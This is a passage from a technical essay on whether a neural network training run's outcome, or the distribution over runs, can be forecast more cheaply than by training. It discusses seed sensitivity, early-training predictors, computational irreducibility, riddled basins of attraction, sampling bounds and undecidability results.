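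*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more precise result for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The frequencies compete separately within each neuron. A frequency has an advantage if it starts large and its phases in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are well aligned. The phase is the position of the wave's peak, and in a trained neuron the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one. The frequency with the best combination of initial size and alignment grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. In principle, a forecaster could therefore work out each neuron's final frequency before training starts.

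There may be little to predict about which frequencies the network as a whole learns. He and colleagues trained networks with 512 neurons and p = 23, which allows 11 frequencies, and the neurons together covered all 11. If each neuron's frequency were drawn independently and with equal odds, the chance that any frequency would be missing would be about 1 in 10²⁰. The seed determines which neuron learns which frequency, but almost every seed produces a network with all 11.

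Sometimes runs share the same starting weights, so those weights can't be used to predict which runs will do worse. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), every run of a given pretrained image model started from identical weights, and only the order of the training data varied. For two of the model and dataset combinations, the five runs split into two groups on unfamiliar images, with one or two runs doing much worse than the others on all three tests. The data order is also available before training, but nobody has a way to predict the outcome from it with little compute.

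A larger experiment gives a rough measure of how well the starting weights predict a run's outcome. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT, combining different starting weights for the new final layer with different data orders. On the three smaller datasets, the standard deviation in performance was 0.061, 0.069 and 0.101 across all runs, and 0.058, 0.066 and 0.090 among runs with the same starting weights. Knowing the starting weights therefore removed only about 10% to 20% of the variance on these datasets, and almost none on the largest dataset.

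### Sensitivity falls as training proceeds

The copying experiments by Kwok and colleagues also show how quickly a run becomes less sensitive to disturbances. After training an image classifier and its disturbed copy to the end, they blended the two networks' weights in different proportions and measured how much the loss rose between them. A rise, which they call a *barrier*, means that the networks ended up in different valleys of the loss rather than the same one.

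A small disturbance at the start of training produced a barrier between the two copies of the network, but the same disturbance had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only very large disturbances, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks didn't remove the barriers, so the copies probably computed different functions. A wider, shallower network with a more gradual increase in step size was less sensitive at the start, but a barrier remained.

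A forecast from the starting weights may require knowing them exactly, especially if the boundaries between basins of attraction are fractal. A little later in training, approximate knowledge of the weights is usually enough to tell which basin a run will reach. A few hundred steps of ordinary training made MAGIC's predictions work, probably because starting after those steps skips the most sensitive period.

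Two networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual questions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this kind of disagreement directly. They trained small models to predict text one character at a time, split runs into branches at various points, and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. Then they compared how much the branches' final predictions disagreed with how much those of fully independent runs did. The share of disagreement that disappeared was roughly

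1 − R ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the branches shared and R is the share of disagreement that remained. By this formula, sharing the first 0.5% of training leaves 92% of the disagreement, sharing the first eighth leaves 66%, and sharing half leaves 37%. For nine-tenths it gives 18%, but that is an extrapolation, since the longest shared portion in the experiment was 62.5%. The formula must also fail near the end, because it leaves 14% of the disagreement when the branches share everything.

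A run can therefore become resistant to small disturbances long before its predictions are settled. Kwok and colleagues made one small change and kept the remaining data in the same order, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reordered all the remaining data. The studies also used different models and measurements, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### Reading the outcome from early training

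To predict a run's outcome from its early part, a forecaster has to know what to measure. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, recorded the loss, training accuracy, size of the weights and consistency of the gradients in 23,788 short runs. Measurements from the first five of 15 passes through the data, together with the hyperparameters, explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy.

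The runs had different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and no combination of settings appeared with more than one seed, so the predictor mainly had to tell good settings from bad ones rather than distinguish between seeds. For one network on CIFAR-10, its average error was 3.2 percentage points, about twenty times the standard deviation between seeds in Jordan's full-length CIFAR-10 runs. Jordan used a different network and trained it for longer, but the gap is large enough that the predictor probably couldn't tell ordinary seeds apart.

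The BERT experiment is a better test because the settings were the same and only the seeds changed. Some runs failed completely, and a developer could often identify them early. On one dataset, this was possible halfway through the first of three passes through the data. On the three smaller datasets, the ranking of runs partway through the first pass was close to the final ranking, while on the largest, the ranking took about two passes to get that close. Stopping poor runs early therefore saved computation. On one dataset, with enough computation for 20 full runs, the best strategy was to start 41, stop all but the best 11 after 30% of training, and finish those.

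Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, compared the paths that training runs take. They trained 40 seeds on each of several tasks and tracked 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigns each moment of training to one of a few states and estimates how runs move between them.

In modular addition, the runs' paths split early, and some runs took detours and learned the task thousands of passes later than others. The share of time a run spent in each state explained 97.7% of the variation in when it learned the task. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, all 40 runs took the same path, and the share of time in each state explained only 9.4% of the variation. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilize the image network, its paths also split near the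 start.

The calculation behind these percentages uses the whole path, so, as Hu and colleagues make clear, they don't measure forecasting accuracy. A run that learns late has less time left for the states that follow learning, so some of the fit is probably automatic. The early forks are more useful for forecasting. Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to the PolyPythias language models and found that most seeds followed the same simple path, except for the two unusual runs at 410 million parameters. The paths of smaller models also helped predict those of larger ones, so a developer might learn the normal path from small models and watch for departures from it when training a large one.

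### From the distribution to a single outcome

All of these forecasts work by ruling out runs that don't match what the forecaster knows. Take again a setup whose runs learn either rule A or rule B, and let h_t be everything the forecaster has seen by step t. The forecast at that point is

p_t = P(rule B | h_t)

Before the forecaster knows anything about the run, p_0 is the share of all runs that learn rule B, which is the distribution forecast. Each observation narrows the set to runs with the same observed history, and p_t is the share of those that learn rule B. At the end, if the forecaster can tell which rule the model has learned, p_t is 0 or 1. The distribution forecast and the single-run forecast are therefore two ends of a scale, with forecasts made partway through the run in between.

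The remaining variance, p_t(1 − p_t), never increases on average, but it can increase for a particular run. If an early test raises the chance of rule B from 10% to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the forecaster has learned that this run is harder to predict than most.

Watching the run gives no new information to a forecaster who already knows the seed, code and hardware, but it saves some calculation because the run has already done part of it.

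### Late changes

Sometimes a run ends differently than its early signs suggested. This doesn't always mean the forecast was bad, since an outcome with a 2% chance should still happen in about one run in fifty.

The best-known late change is *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to get them right. Extrapolating test accuracy from before the change would wrongly suggest that the run had failed, but Hu and colleagues found an early sign of the change in the size of the weights. In the modular addition runs that generalized fastest, the overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations soon after memorization. In slower runs, it fell by either 0.6 or 2.1.

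He and colleagues attribute the late change to weight decay, a steady pull of every weight toward zero. After memorization, weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies that the network has already started to learn. Test accuracy changes suddenly, but the network has been changing all along, so a better measurement could give earlier warning. The delay also depends on the setup. When Hu and colleagues added a stabilizing component and used smaller batches, the networks learned modular addition about 30 times faster, with little difference between seeds.

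Other late changes may be much harder to foresee. Some of the small transformers that learned to form questions never settled on a rule, so the result of such a run depends on when the developer stops it.

A new stage of training can also make an outcome that seemed settled uncertain again. Kwok and colleagues expected longer pretraining to make fine-tuning more stable, and for their image models it did. But when they fine-tuned BERT checkpoints on five language tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the most sensitive to disturbances on two of the tasks. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on maths problems. A developer who forecasts the final model from a pretraining checkpoint therefore can't assume that a later checkpoint will give a more reliable forecast.

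## What do irreducibility arguments show about a single run?

Measurements from early in a run have so far given only rough forecasts of how it will end. Better methods may improve these forecasts, but some researchers suspect there is a limit to how much, because the only way to find the result of training may be to carry it out. In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting it takes almost as many steps as the process itself. If training were irreducible, forecasting a run's outcome from a known seed would take about as much computation as the run itself.

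### What counts as a shortcut

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. Each cell's next colour depends only on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. A pattern that starts from one black cell is at most 2n + 1 cells wide after n steps, so computing the first n steps takes about n² cell updates.

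Some rules have a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of rule 158, whose rows all follow a simple repeating pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can write row n directly in about n operations, so the millionth row takes roughly a million operations instead of a trillion. Rules 30 and 110 have no obvious pattern of this kind, but Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any of the 256 rules is truly irreducible.

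Training has shortcuts too, in special cases. Take a network in the lazy limit described earlier, with a squared-error loss, a constant step size and updates that use the whole dataset. Each step multiplies the distance to the end point θ* by the same matrix, so

θ_t − θ* = (I − ηH)^t (θ_0 − θ*)

where H is the curvature of the loss. Squaring the matrix I − ηH 20 times gives its 1,048,576th power, so 20 matrix multiplications replace more than a million training steps. (In a large network each multiplication costs far more than a training step, so this saves computation only in very long runs.) A faster chip is not a shortcut in this sense, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains, because it still performs every step.

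Zwirn and Delahaye call a process irreducible, roughly, if any program that can find state n for every n has to pass through results from which one could quickly recover each earlier state. They prove that no program can compute such a process faster than by simulating it. A simpler definition, that no formula gives step n, is too vague because it depends on which operations a formula may use, as *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out. Requiring every program to go through exactly the same states as the process would be too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one, which would avoid the original states without saving any work.

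This definition is about general methods. A program can produce any single finite result quickly by printing it, so irreducibility can apply to a training setup with all its seeds and run lengths, but not to one run. This is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know what to print. More importantly, the definition ignores constant factors. A method that predicted every outcome with 1% of the compute used for training would be very valuable, and irreducibility would not rule it out.

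### Chaos, undecidability and expense

In a *chaotic* process, small errors grow exponentially. One example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole-number part each time. An error of one part in a trillion grows to the size of the number itself after about 40 steps. But if the starting number is exactly the fraction p/q, its numerator after n steps is the remainder when 2ⁿp is divided by q. Repeated squaring finds this in roughly log n multiplications, so a chaotic process can still have a shortcut. Chaos, as Wolfram explains, prevents prediction when the starting state is not fully known, whereas irreducibility is an obstacle even when it is.

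A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. Whether it will stop within a million steps is decidable, because an algorithm can run the program for a million steps and check whether it has stopped.

Even if a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, its price is not evidence for or against a shortcut to predicting its outcome.

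### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

Wolfram's August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies irreducibility to neural networks. He replaced the network with a grid of cells, each following one of two simple rules. Instead of using gradient descent, the computer switched the rule of one cell at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One task was to find a grid whose pattern survived for exactly 50 steps, and another was to compute a simple function of a number.

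This crude procedure worked, and different sequences of random changes led to different solutions. Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in most of them. The survival task has a simple solution, in which a single well-placed cell follows the second rule, but the search usually found a complicated one instead.

Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks, from a vast range of complicated computations, ones that happen to do the job, rather than building mechanisms. He expects most such computations to be irreducible, which would rule out a general science that explains how trained networks work. A system whose behaviour we can know in advance has to be reducible, so making a system predictable means giving up the full power of computation.

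The evidence that these computations are irreducible is mostly that they look complicated, which doesn't prove that they are. One of Wolfram's examples is a system whose rows are the decimal digits of successive powers of 2. The pattern looks disordered, but Wolfram explains that repeated squaring gives row n in about n(log n)³ operations, instead of the n² needed to draw every row.

The essay is also mainly about how a trained system works, not which system training will produce. Wolfram's experiments are rather encouraging about predicting the latter. The random changes determined which grid came out, but the grids trained to compute the function almost always computed it accurately, so anyone could have predicted that the next run would probably produce an accurate grid.

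Wolfram accepts that every irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that one can predict without following every step. The pressure of a gas is one, and the smooth loss curve of a large network may be another. Wolfram doubts whether these pockets will include anything people care about. The central question for a forecaster of training runs is whether they do, and one can't settle it from irreducibility alone.

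### The argument in AI alignment

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a late 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, uses irreducibility to argue against trying to predict an AI system's behaviour from its internal workings. It draws on ecology, where some researchers argue that ecosystems are irreducible because their parts interact in so many ways. A highly capable AI agent in a complicated environment would plausibly be irreducible for similar reasons, so the most efficient way to predict what it will do would be to run it in that exact environment. Simplified models could still give reliable predictions, but only limited ones, such as the direction of an effect.

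Several critics accept that detailed prediction is hopeless but deny that safety needs it. One points out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Another objects that the argument would also rule out predicting people, who predict each other quite well from goals, habits and knowledge. A third objection is that the argument treats predictability as a yes-or-no question when it is a matter of degree. For example, chemists can predict far more about unfamiliar cases than ecologists can, though both study complicated systems.

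The post's author agreed about predicting people but instead raised a narrower worry, that a prediction based on a model's internals might fail in an unfamiliar environment. That worry is reasonable, but it is about generalizing from limited evidence, which can go wrong whether or not a process has a shortcut. One commenter defended the post by arguing that the relevant system is the AI together with the world around it, which no computer could simulate. If so, nobody can run the agent in an exact copy of its environment either, and only coarse predictions are possible.

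The AlphaZero reply also applies to training. A run's exact weights are like the program's individual moves, and a property such as which of two rules the network learns is more like the result of the game. A proof that predicting the weights takes a lot of compute would not show that predicting the rule does too.

### Riddled basins

*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) provides the most concrete evidence that training is hard to predict from its starting weights. The basins in the title are basins of attraction, each a set of starting weights from which training ends in the same place.

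On the simplest map, the colours form regions with smooth borders. A point well inside a region keeps its colour if it moves slightly, and only points near a border are uncertain. Borders can also be fractal, with new detail at every magnification, and fractal borders arise easily in training. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (Liu, 2024) studies how even a very simple departure from a bowl-shaped loss can produce one between the hyperparameters that work and those that make training diverge. Even so, almost every point on such a map lies inside a region, not on a border, and a precise enough measurement will determine its colour.

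In a *riddled* basin, every patch around every point, however small, contains other points that lead to different outcomes. Those points take up a nonzero share of the patch's area.

To measure this, Ly and Gong train pairs of networks from starting points that differ by at most about ε in each weight. Let f(ε) be the fraction of pairs that end in different places. Over a range of small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

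where φ is the *uncertainty exponent*. Halving the uncertainty f means shrinking ε by a factor of 2^(1/φ). With a smooth border φ is 1, so knowing the start twice as precisely halves the uncertainty. With φ = 0.1, it takes about a thousand times the precision. With φ = 0, extra precision doesn't help at all.

Ly and Gong first analyse a network with two neurons and four weights. If the two neurons start with identical weights, gradient descent updates them identically, so they stay identical, and if their weights start as exact opposites, they stay opposites. Each arrangement forms a plane in the space of weights, and training can draw other starting points toward either plane.

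With a large learning rate, weights that reach a plane keep jumping around it chaotically. The plane attracts nearby runs on average but repels them at some exceptional points. A run that passes close to one of these points can escape to the other plane or diverge to infinity. Because the motion on the plane is chaotic, the starting points that lead to an escape are scattered throughout the basin, which makes the basin riddled.

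Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs at each value of ε and found φ = 0.080. Halving the uncertainty therefore requires about 5,800 times the precision, or nearly four orders of magnitude. (An earlier version of the paper gave φ = 0.0126, which would have required about 24 orders of magnitude.) This is a severe obstacle but not an absolute one, because standard 32-bit arithmetic holds about seven significant digits, and if the trend continued over seven orders of magnitude, the uncertainty would fall by nearly three quarters.

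Ly and Gong found a more extreme result in a deeper network, VGG-12, a 12-layer image classifier that they shrank to 12,036 weights. They trained it on the MNIST handwritten digits after mislabelling half of the training images, and kept the batches in the same order so that runs differed only in their starting weights. Some neurons' weights shrank almost to zero during training, and Ly and Gong defined a run's destination as the set of neurons this had happened to after 30 passes through the data.

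A grid of 255 by 255 starting points on one plane led to 1,772 different destinations. Around one of these starting points, the exponent φ, which describes how quickly uncertainty about the destination shrinks as the starting point is specified more precisely, was 0.000 ± 0.002. Even if φ were 0.002, halving the uncertainty would require specifying the starting point about 150 orders of magnitude more precisely. The exponent was also indistinguishable from zero when the labels were correct.

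### Does riddling make a run unpredictable?

The earlier version of the paper concluded that the only way to learn where a run ends up is to follow training to its end. The November 2026 revision rightly drops that claim, because riddling limits what someone can predict from *approximate* starting weights, and a forecaster who has the seed knows the weights exactly.

A run's destination can be extremely sensitive to its starting weights and still be predictable by a shortcut. Suppose the destination depended only on whether the sum of the binary digits of all the starting weights was even or odd. Changing any one digit would change the destination, and φ would be zero down to the last digit. Yet a computer could predict the destination in one quick pass over the weights. Real training is surely nothing like this, but the example shows that a φ near zero doesn't prove irreducibility.

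Undecidability doesn't apply to a real training run. The run stops after a fixed number of steps, and the computer stores each weight with finite precision, so one can always find the outcome by simulating the run. Ly and Gong now mention undecidability only for idealized systems, when asking where a process would end up if it ran forever with infinitely precise numbers.

A run of fixed length can't be strictly riddled either. With exact arithmetic and smooth neurons, the final weights depend continuously on the starting weights, so a small enough disturbance would leave almost every run's destination unchanged. Ordinary chaos combined with many possible destinations could also explain why φ looks like zero. Thirty passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images in batches of 128 take about 14,000 steps. If small differences grew by an average of only 0.12% per step, they would be about 20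 million times larger by the end of the run, enough to turn a change in the seventh digit into a completely different network. Ly and Gong themselves call the deep-network results "consistent with riddling". Whether the cause is riddling or ordinary chaos hardly matters to a forecaster, because the starting weights have no further digits to measure.

Differences in behaviour between the destinations matter more. Many of the 1,772 destinations could be the same solution with its neurons in a different order, since swapping neurons doesn't change what a network computes.

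The revised paper largely answers this objection by comparing predictions directly, which shows that the differences are real. Pairs of VGG-12 networks with nearly identical starting weights disagreed on about 2.9% of images, and making the starting weights even closer did not change this figure. Ly and Gong got similar results with 32 different measures of how alike two networks are.

But these differences are small. Apart from runs in which the whole network collapsed toward zero and could only guess, every starting point on the grid gave a good classifier, with an average test accuracy of 97.6% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When two networks disagree on an image, at least one of them is wrong, so two networks that each get 2.4% of images wrong can disagree on at most 4.8%. Except in the collapsed runs, the starting weights affect which images a network gets wrong much more than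 how many, as with Jordan's CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The disagreement was much larger when Ly and Gong fine-tuned BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Pairs of models disagreed on 27% of reviews on average, even after Ly and Gong reduced the initial difference by ten orders of magnitude. With only two possible answers, one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the models' average error rate must have been at least 13.5%. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from runs that failed outright, as some BERT runs did in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. If so, even a property as coarse and important as whether fine-tuning works can depend on tiny initial differences.

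The sensitivity also depends on the training setup. With a learning rate 500 times smaller, the BERT models disagreed on only 0.1% of reviews. The four-weight model had no riddling at a learning rate of 0.1, a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.7. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montufar (2026) prove a similar dependence on step size for matrix factorization, which means writing a matrix as a product of simpler ones. Near the largest step size at which training still converges, an arbitrarily small change to the starting point can substantially change the outcome, while training is stable at smaller step sizes. They also observed chaos in deep networks trained on real data.

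A developer could in principle make training more predictable by taking smaller steps, but in most of the setups that Ly and Gong tested, the learning rates that made outcomes reproducible also gave worse performance. They suggest that removing some of a network's symmetries might help instead, because those symmetries create the planes that attract different runs.

### What a cheap forecast would have to overcome

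In the VGG-12 experiment, flipping the last binary digit of one weight was enough to change which neurons vanished. A forecaster who replaces training with a smaller network, fewer steps or a handful of summary statistics introduces errors far larger than rounding, so an approximate method would almost certainly get such details wrong. Predicting them would take an exact shortcut, and nobody has found one for ordinary networks. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists, so this doesn't establish irreducibility. It is still a strong practical reason not to expect to predict a run's exact weights, its vanished neurons or its answers to borderline questions with much less computation than training takes.

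Irreducibility is a much weaker reason to give up on forecasting rules or goals. In the idealized XOR network, for example, rounding errors would almost never change the signs that determine a run's outcome. The networks in Ly and Gong's experiments were small, since measuring φ means training thousands of copies, and none of the tasks had two rules that fit the data equally well.

The same method could show how sensitive such choices are. Researchers could train the small grammar models in pairs from nearly identical starting weights and count how often the two learn different rules. If that fraction fell quickly as the starting points got closer, most starting points would lie well inside a basin, and an approximate forecast from the starting weights might work. If the fraction stayed the same, a forecaster would have to wait until the run became less sensitive to small disturbances. In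 the copying experiments by Kwok and colleagues, this happened well before the end of training.

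## Do irreducibility arguments also rule out predicting the distribution?

Even if the only way to find the result of a known seed is to carry out the run, the odds over all seeds might still be easy to find. For example, predicting how one coin toss will land takes a detailed simulation, but giving the odds takes none. Irreducibility alone doesn't establish whether training is like a coin toss. Depending on the setup, computing the distribution can be as hard as computing one run, much harder, or trivial.

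### Sampling puts a ceiling on the cost

Anyone who can carry out one run can carry out many with random seeds and count the results. Let p be the probability of some outcome and p̂ the fraction of n runs that have it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

About 1.84/ε² runs are therefore enough to get within ε of the true probability with 95% confidence. That is about 740 runs for an error of 5 percentage points and 18,400 for an error of 1 point. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network, the length of training or how chaotic training is. If one run takes T operations, estimating the probability takes at most about 1.84T/ε² operations.

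The same 740 runs are enough to estimate the whole distribution of a test score. The estimated share of runs that score below a threshold is within 5 percentage points of the true share, for all thresholds at once. Sampling only works for coarse properties like this one. It can't estimate the probability of each possible list of weights, because no list would ever come up twice.

So for training runs that stop, irreducibility could at most show that no method of predicting the distribution of a coarse property takes much less compute than sampling. Frontier runs are so expensive that this would still rule out the forecast in practice. To need far fewer than 1/ε² runs, a forecaster has to use some knowledge of how training works, because the outcomes of the runs alone won't be enough.

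The sampling argument can fail for processes that never stop. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2019) studies the rule x → ax(1 − x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. For certain values of a, almost every starting number leads to the same long-run statistics, but no algorithm can compute them, even with access to as many digits of a as it needs. The sequence can stay near one repeating cycle for a long time, then leave it and stay near another for much longer, and no program can work out how long a simulation must run to reveal the statistics.

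Such values of a are rare, and the problem doesn't arise for real training runs, which stop.

### When every run gives the same result

Averaging over seeds doesn't make prediction easier if every seed leads to the same result. If a yes-or-no outcome doesn't depend on the seed, the probability of yes is either 0 or 1, so a forecast of that probability that is off by less than 0.5 is enough to determine the outcome. Any shortcut for predicting the distribution would therefore also predict the result of a single run.

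Such setups exist, and their common result can be arbitrarily hard to compute, because gradient descent can carry out any computation if someone designs the network for it. *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) starts with an ordinary network and any program that computes weights for that network from the training data, then adds layers so that gradient descent on the enlarged network follows the program step by step.

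Each state of the program corresponds to a corner of a many-dimensional shape. Welper chooses the loss so that a training step from any corner leads to the corner for the program's next state. If the program takes k steps, training takes k + 1, and the ordinary network ends up with exactly the weights the program computed. Training is not random, because the starting weights are always the same and every step uses the whole dataset.

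Some of these programs have no shortcut. If a predictor could find the yes-or-no result of any T-step program in far fewer than T steps, someone could write a T-step program that runs the predictor on its own code and returns the opposite answer. The predictor would then be wrong about that program. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Combined with Welper's construction, this argument means no general method can forecast the outcome distribution of every possible training setup in many fewer steps than training takes.

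A forecaster who knew which program a network contained could still save some work by running the program directly, without computing gradients, but would have to run every step of the program. Welper doesn't intend the design for practical use, and it has parts that ordinary training lacks, including a special update rule for the weights that record the program's state.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a related result that allows for some randomness. They show that training on one random example at a time can match the accuracy of any efficient learning algorithm, given the right starting weights. These weights are designed without knowing what the network will have to learn. The result still holds if every weight is slightly off at every step, but the allowed error is tiny. For 100-bit inputs and 10,000 examples, it would be about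 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than the rounding error in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that their common result is easy to predict. But a forecaster who already knows that all runs agree needs to sample only one to find the result.

### When the exact odds are harder than any run

A distribution can also be much harder to compute than a single run. Take a logical formula such as

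(x or y) and (not x or z)

where x, y and z can each be true or false. Let the seed choose the three values at random, and let the outcome be whether the formula comes out true. Finding the result for one seed is easy, since it only takes substituting the three values. To find the exact probability, we have to count how many of the eight possible assignments make the formula true. Here it is four, so the probability is 1/2.

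With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. Checking one is still easy, but counting the successful ones is among the hardest problems in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting the possible inputs that pass a test a computer can run quickly on each. No known method counts them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables. Such a method would prove that P = NP, because the count also shows whether any assignment succeeds.

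Because gradient descent can carry out any computation, a designer could build a training setup in which forecasting a single run is quick but forecasting the exact distribution over outcomes is infeasible.

The problem is hard only if the exact probability is required. About 740 runs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, however many variables the formula has. A developer can also use sampling to find out whether a probability is above 10%, unless the true value is extremely close to 10%.

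Sampling doesn't help determine whether *any* seed leads to a given outcome. If only one of the 10³⁰ assignments makes the formula true, every sample of feasible size will give an estimated probability of zero. Proving that no seed can produce a certain kind of model may therefore be far harder than showing that few do.

A small change to the setup makes the odds trivial to predict. Suppose every run does the same irreducible yes-or-no computation, then reverses the answer if the first bit of its seed is 1. Someone who knows the seed still has to do the whole computation to predict the run. But exactly half of all seeds give yes, whatever the computation's answer is, so anyone can predict the distribution without doing the computation. This example is artificial, but it shows that the distribution can be easy to predict even when each run is irreducible.

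### Designed starts and random starts

These worst cases may not apply to ordinary training, because the universality proofs rely on carefully designed starting weights, while developers normally begin pretraining from random ones. Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent becomes much less powerful under seemingly harmless conditions.

Their main example is learning a parity. Someone secretly picks some of the n positions in a string of bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. An efficient algorithm can learn the secret positions from examples, and so can training on single examples from the designed start. But if each step averages over a large batch and adds a little noise to the weights, then for any starting weights

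average accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here σ is the size of the noise and m is the batch size. J is the total length of the steps training would take if the labels were random, and C is the average squared correlation between two random target functions. For parities, C is 2⁻ⁿ because two different parities are uncorrelated.

If J/σ is a million, n is 200, and each step averages over all possible inputs, the average accuracy is less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point above 50%. So we can use the theorem to predict the average result over runs for any architecture, without any training. This works because averaging over so many examples removes almost all information about which parity was chosen. With one example per step, the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

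Random initial weights don't help either. Their distribution treats all positions in the string alike, so if training can't learn a randomly chosen parity, it can't learn a typical fixed one. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random weights fails whenever the target is nearly uncorrelated with what random networks compute, even without added noise and even when training uses one example at a time. If they are right, ordinary pretraining can't carry out arbitrary computations, and the designed networks are weak evidence about pretraining.

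A training process that can't run every program can still have an outcome distribution that is hard to calculate. Results about random starts also don't apply to fine-tuning, which starts from weights that a very long computation has already shaped.

### Irreducible systems with predictable features

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility in the 256 simple cellular automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced each block with one coarse cell, and searched for a rule that the coarse cells follow by themselves. The requirement is

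C(f^(Nt)(a)) = g^t(C(a))

where a is the starting row, f is one step of the original rule, g is one step of the coarse rule, and C turns a row of cells into a row of coarse cells. In other words, running the original automaton and then blurring the result has to give the same picture as blurring the start and running the coarse rule.

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes and colour a coarse cell black only if all three are black, the coarse cells follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Every black region therefore loses a cell at each end per step, so a region w coarse cells wide disappears after about w/2 steps.

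Rule 110 is a harder case because it can imitate any computer, and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as irreducible. (Zwirn and Delahaye, who use a stricter definition, leave the question open.) Rule 110 also has a predictable coarse version, but it predicts only that the five-cell pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the starting row, which is true but nearly useless.

The remaining 16 rules, including rule 30, resisted every attempt. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether more computing power would have changed that.

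Rule 110 supports Wolfram's doubt that the predictable features will be the interesting ones, while rule 146 gives more reason to hope that they will be. We don't know which case is closer to a network's choice between two rules.

Coarse-graining can help predict individual outcomes as well as distributions. Rule 128, for example, gives the coarse future of each starting row without using probabilities. If someone found a similar description of how a network comes to learn one rule rather than another, it would help predict single training runs as well as the distribution over them.

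### What noise does to a computation

Randomness can make a system's long-run statistics easier to compute. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, distinguish ordinary chaos, which often leaves a system's statistics predictable, from "Turing chaos", in which the system can imitate any computer. The statistics of such a system may be impossible to compute, because they can depend on whether some program ever stops.

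Braverman and colleagues prove that adding a small random displacement, of size at most ε, at every step makes the long-run statistics computable for almost every ε. An endless computation needs to store unlimited detail, but in a system with a limited number of variables, noise wipes out any detail finer than ε. In principle, one can then divide the possible states into small cells, find the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and solve for the share of time the system spends in each.

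For neural networks, the problem is the number of cells. Ten cells per weight would give 10¹⁰⁰ cells in a network with only 100 weights. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that the computing power of a noisy system depends on its memory, meaning the number of bits it can store reliably despite the noise. An ordinary computer is a noisy physical device, yet it can run long and difficult programs because it has a large memory. A network with billions of weights may also have a large memory. Abbe and Sandon show that at least a designed network can keep computing despite a small amount of noise.

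These theorems are also about processes that go on forever. For training runs that stop, the odds can already be computed by sampling, so the relevant question is whether noise makes it possible to compute them with little compute. The theorems don't guarantee this for large networks.

### A large-scale outcome that no algorithm can predict

Even very coarse properties are not always predictable, as Shiraishi and Matsumoto prove in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization* (2021). They consider a long chain of identical quantum particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours. Most such systems settle into thermal equilibrium, like a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, but some never do.

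Shiraishi and Matsumoto prove that no algorithm can always tell which will happen, even when the starting state is simple and the quantity is an average over the entire chain. They design interactions that make the chain run a program. Even this coarse average then depends on the program's details, because its long-run value is noticeably different if the program ever stops.

Undecidability requires a system of unlimited size. For a finite system, an answer always exists, and the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find it. *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (2025) addresses this difficulty, as does part of *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (2025). The chain, like Welper's network, was deliberately designed. Still, it shows that a coarse property isn't necessarily predictable, so a claim that a coarse property of trained networks is predictable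 needs evidence about that property.

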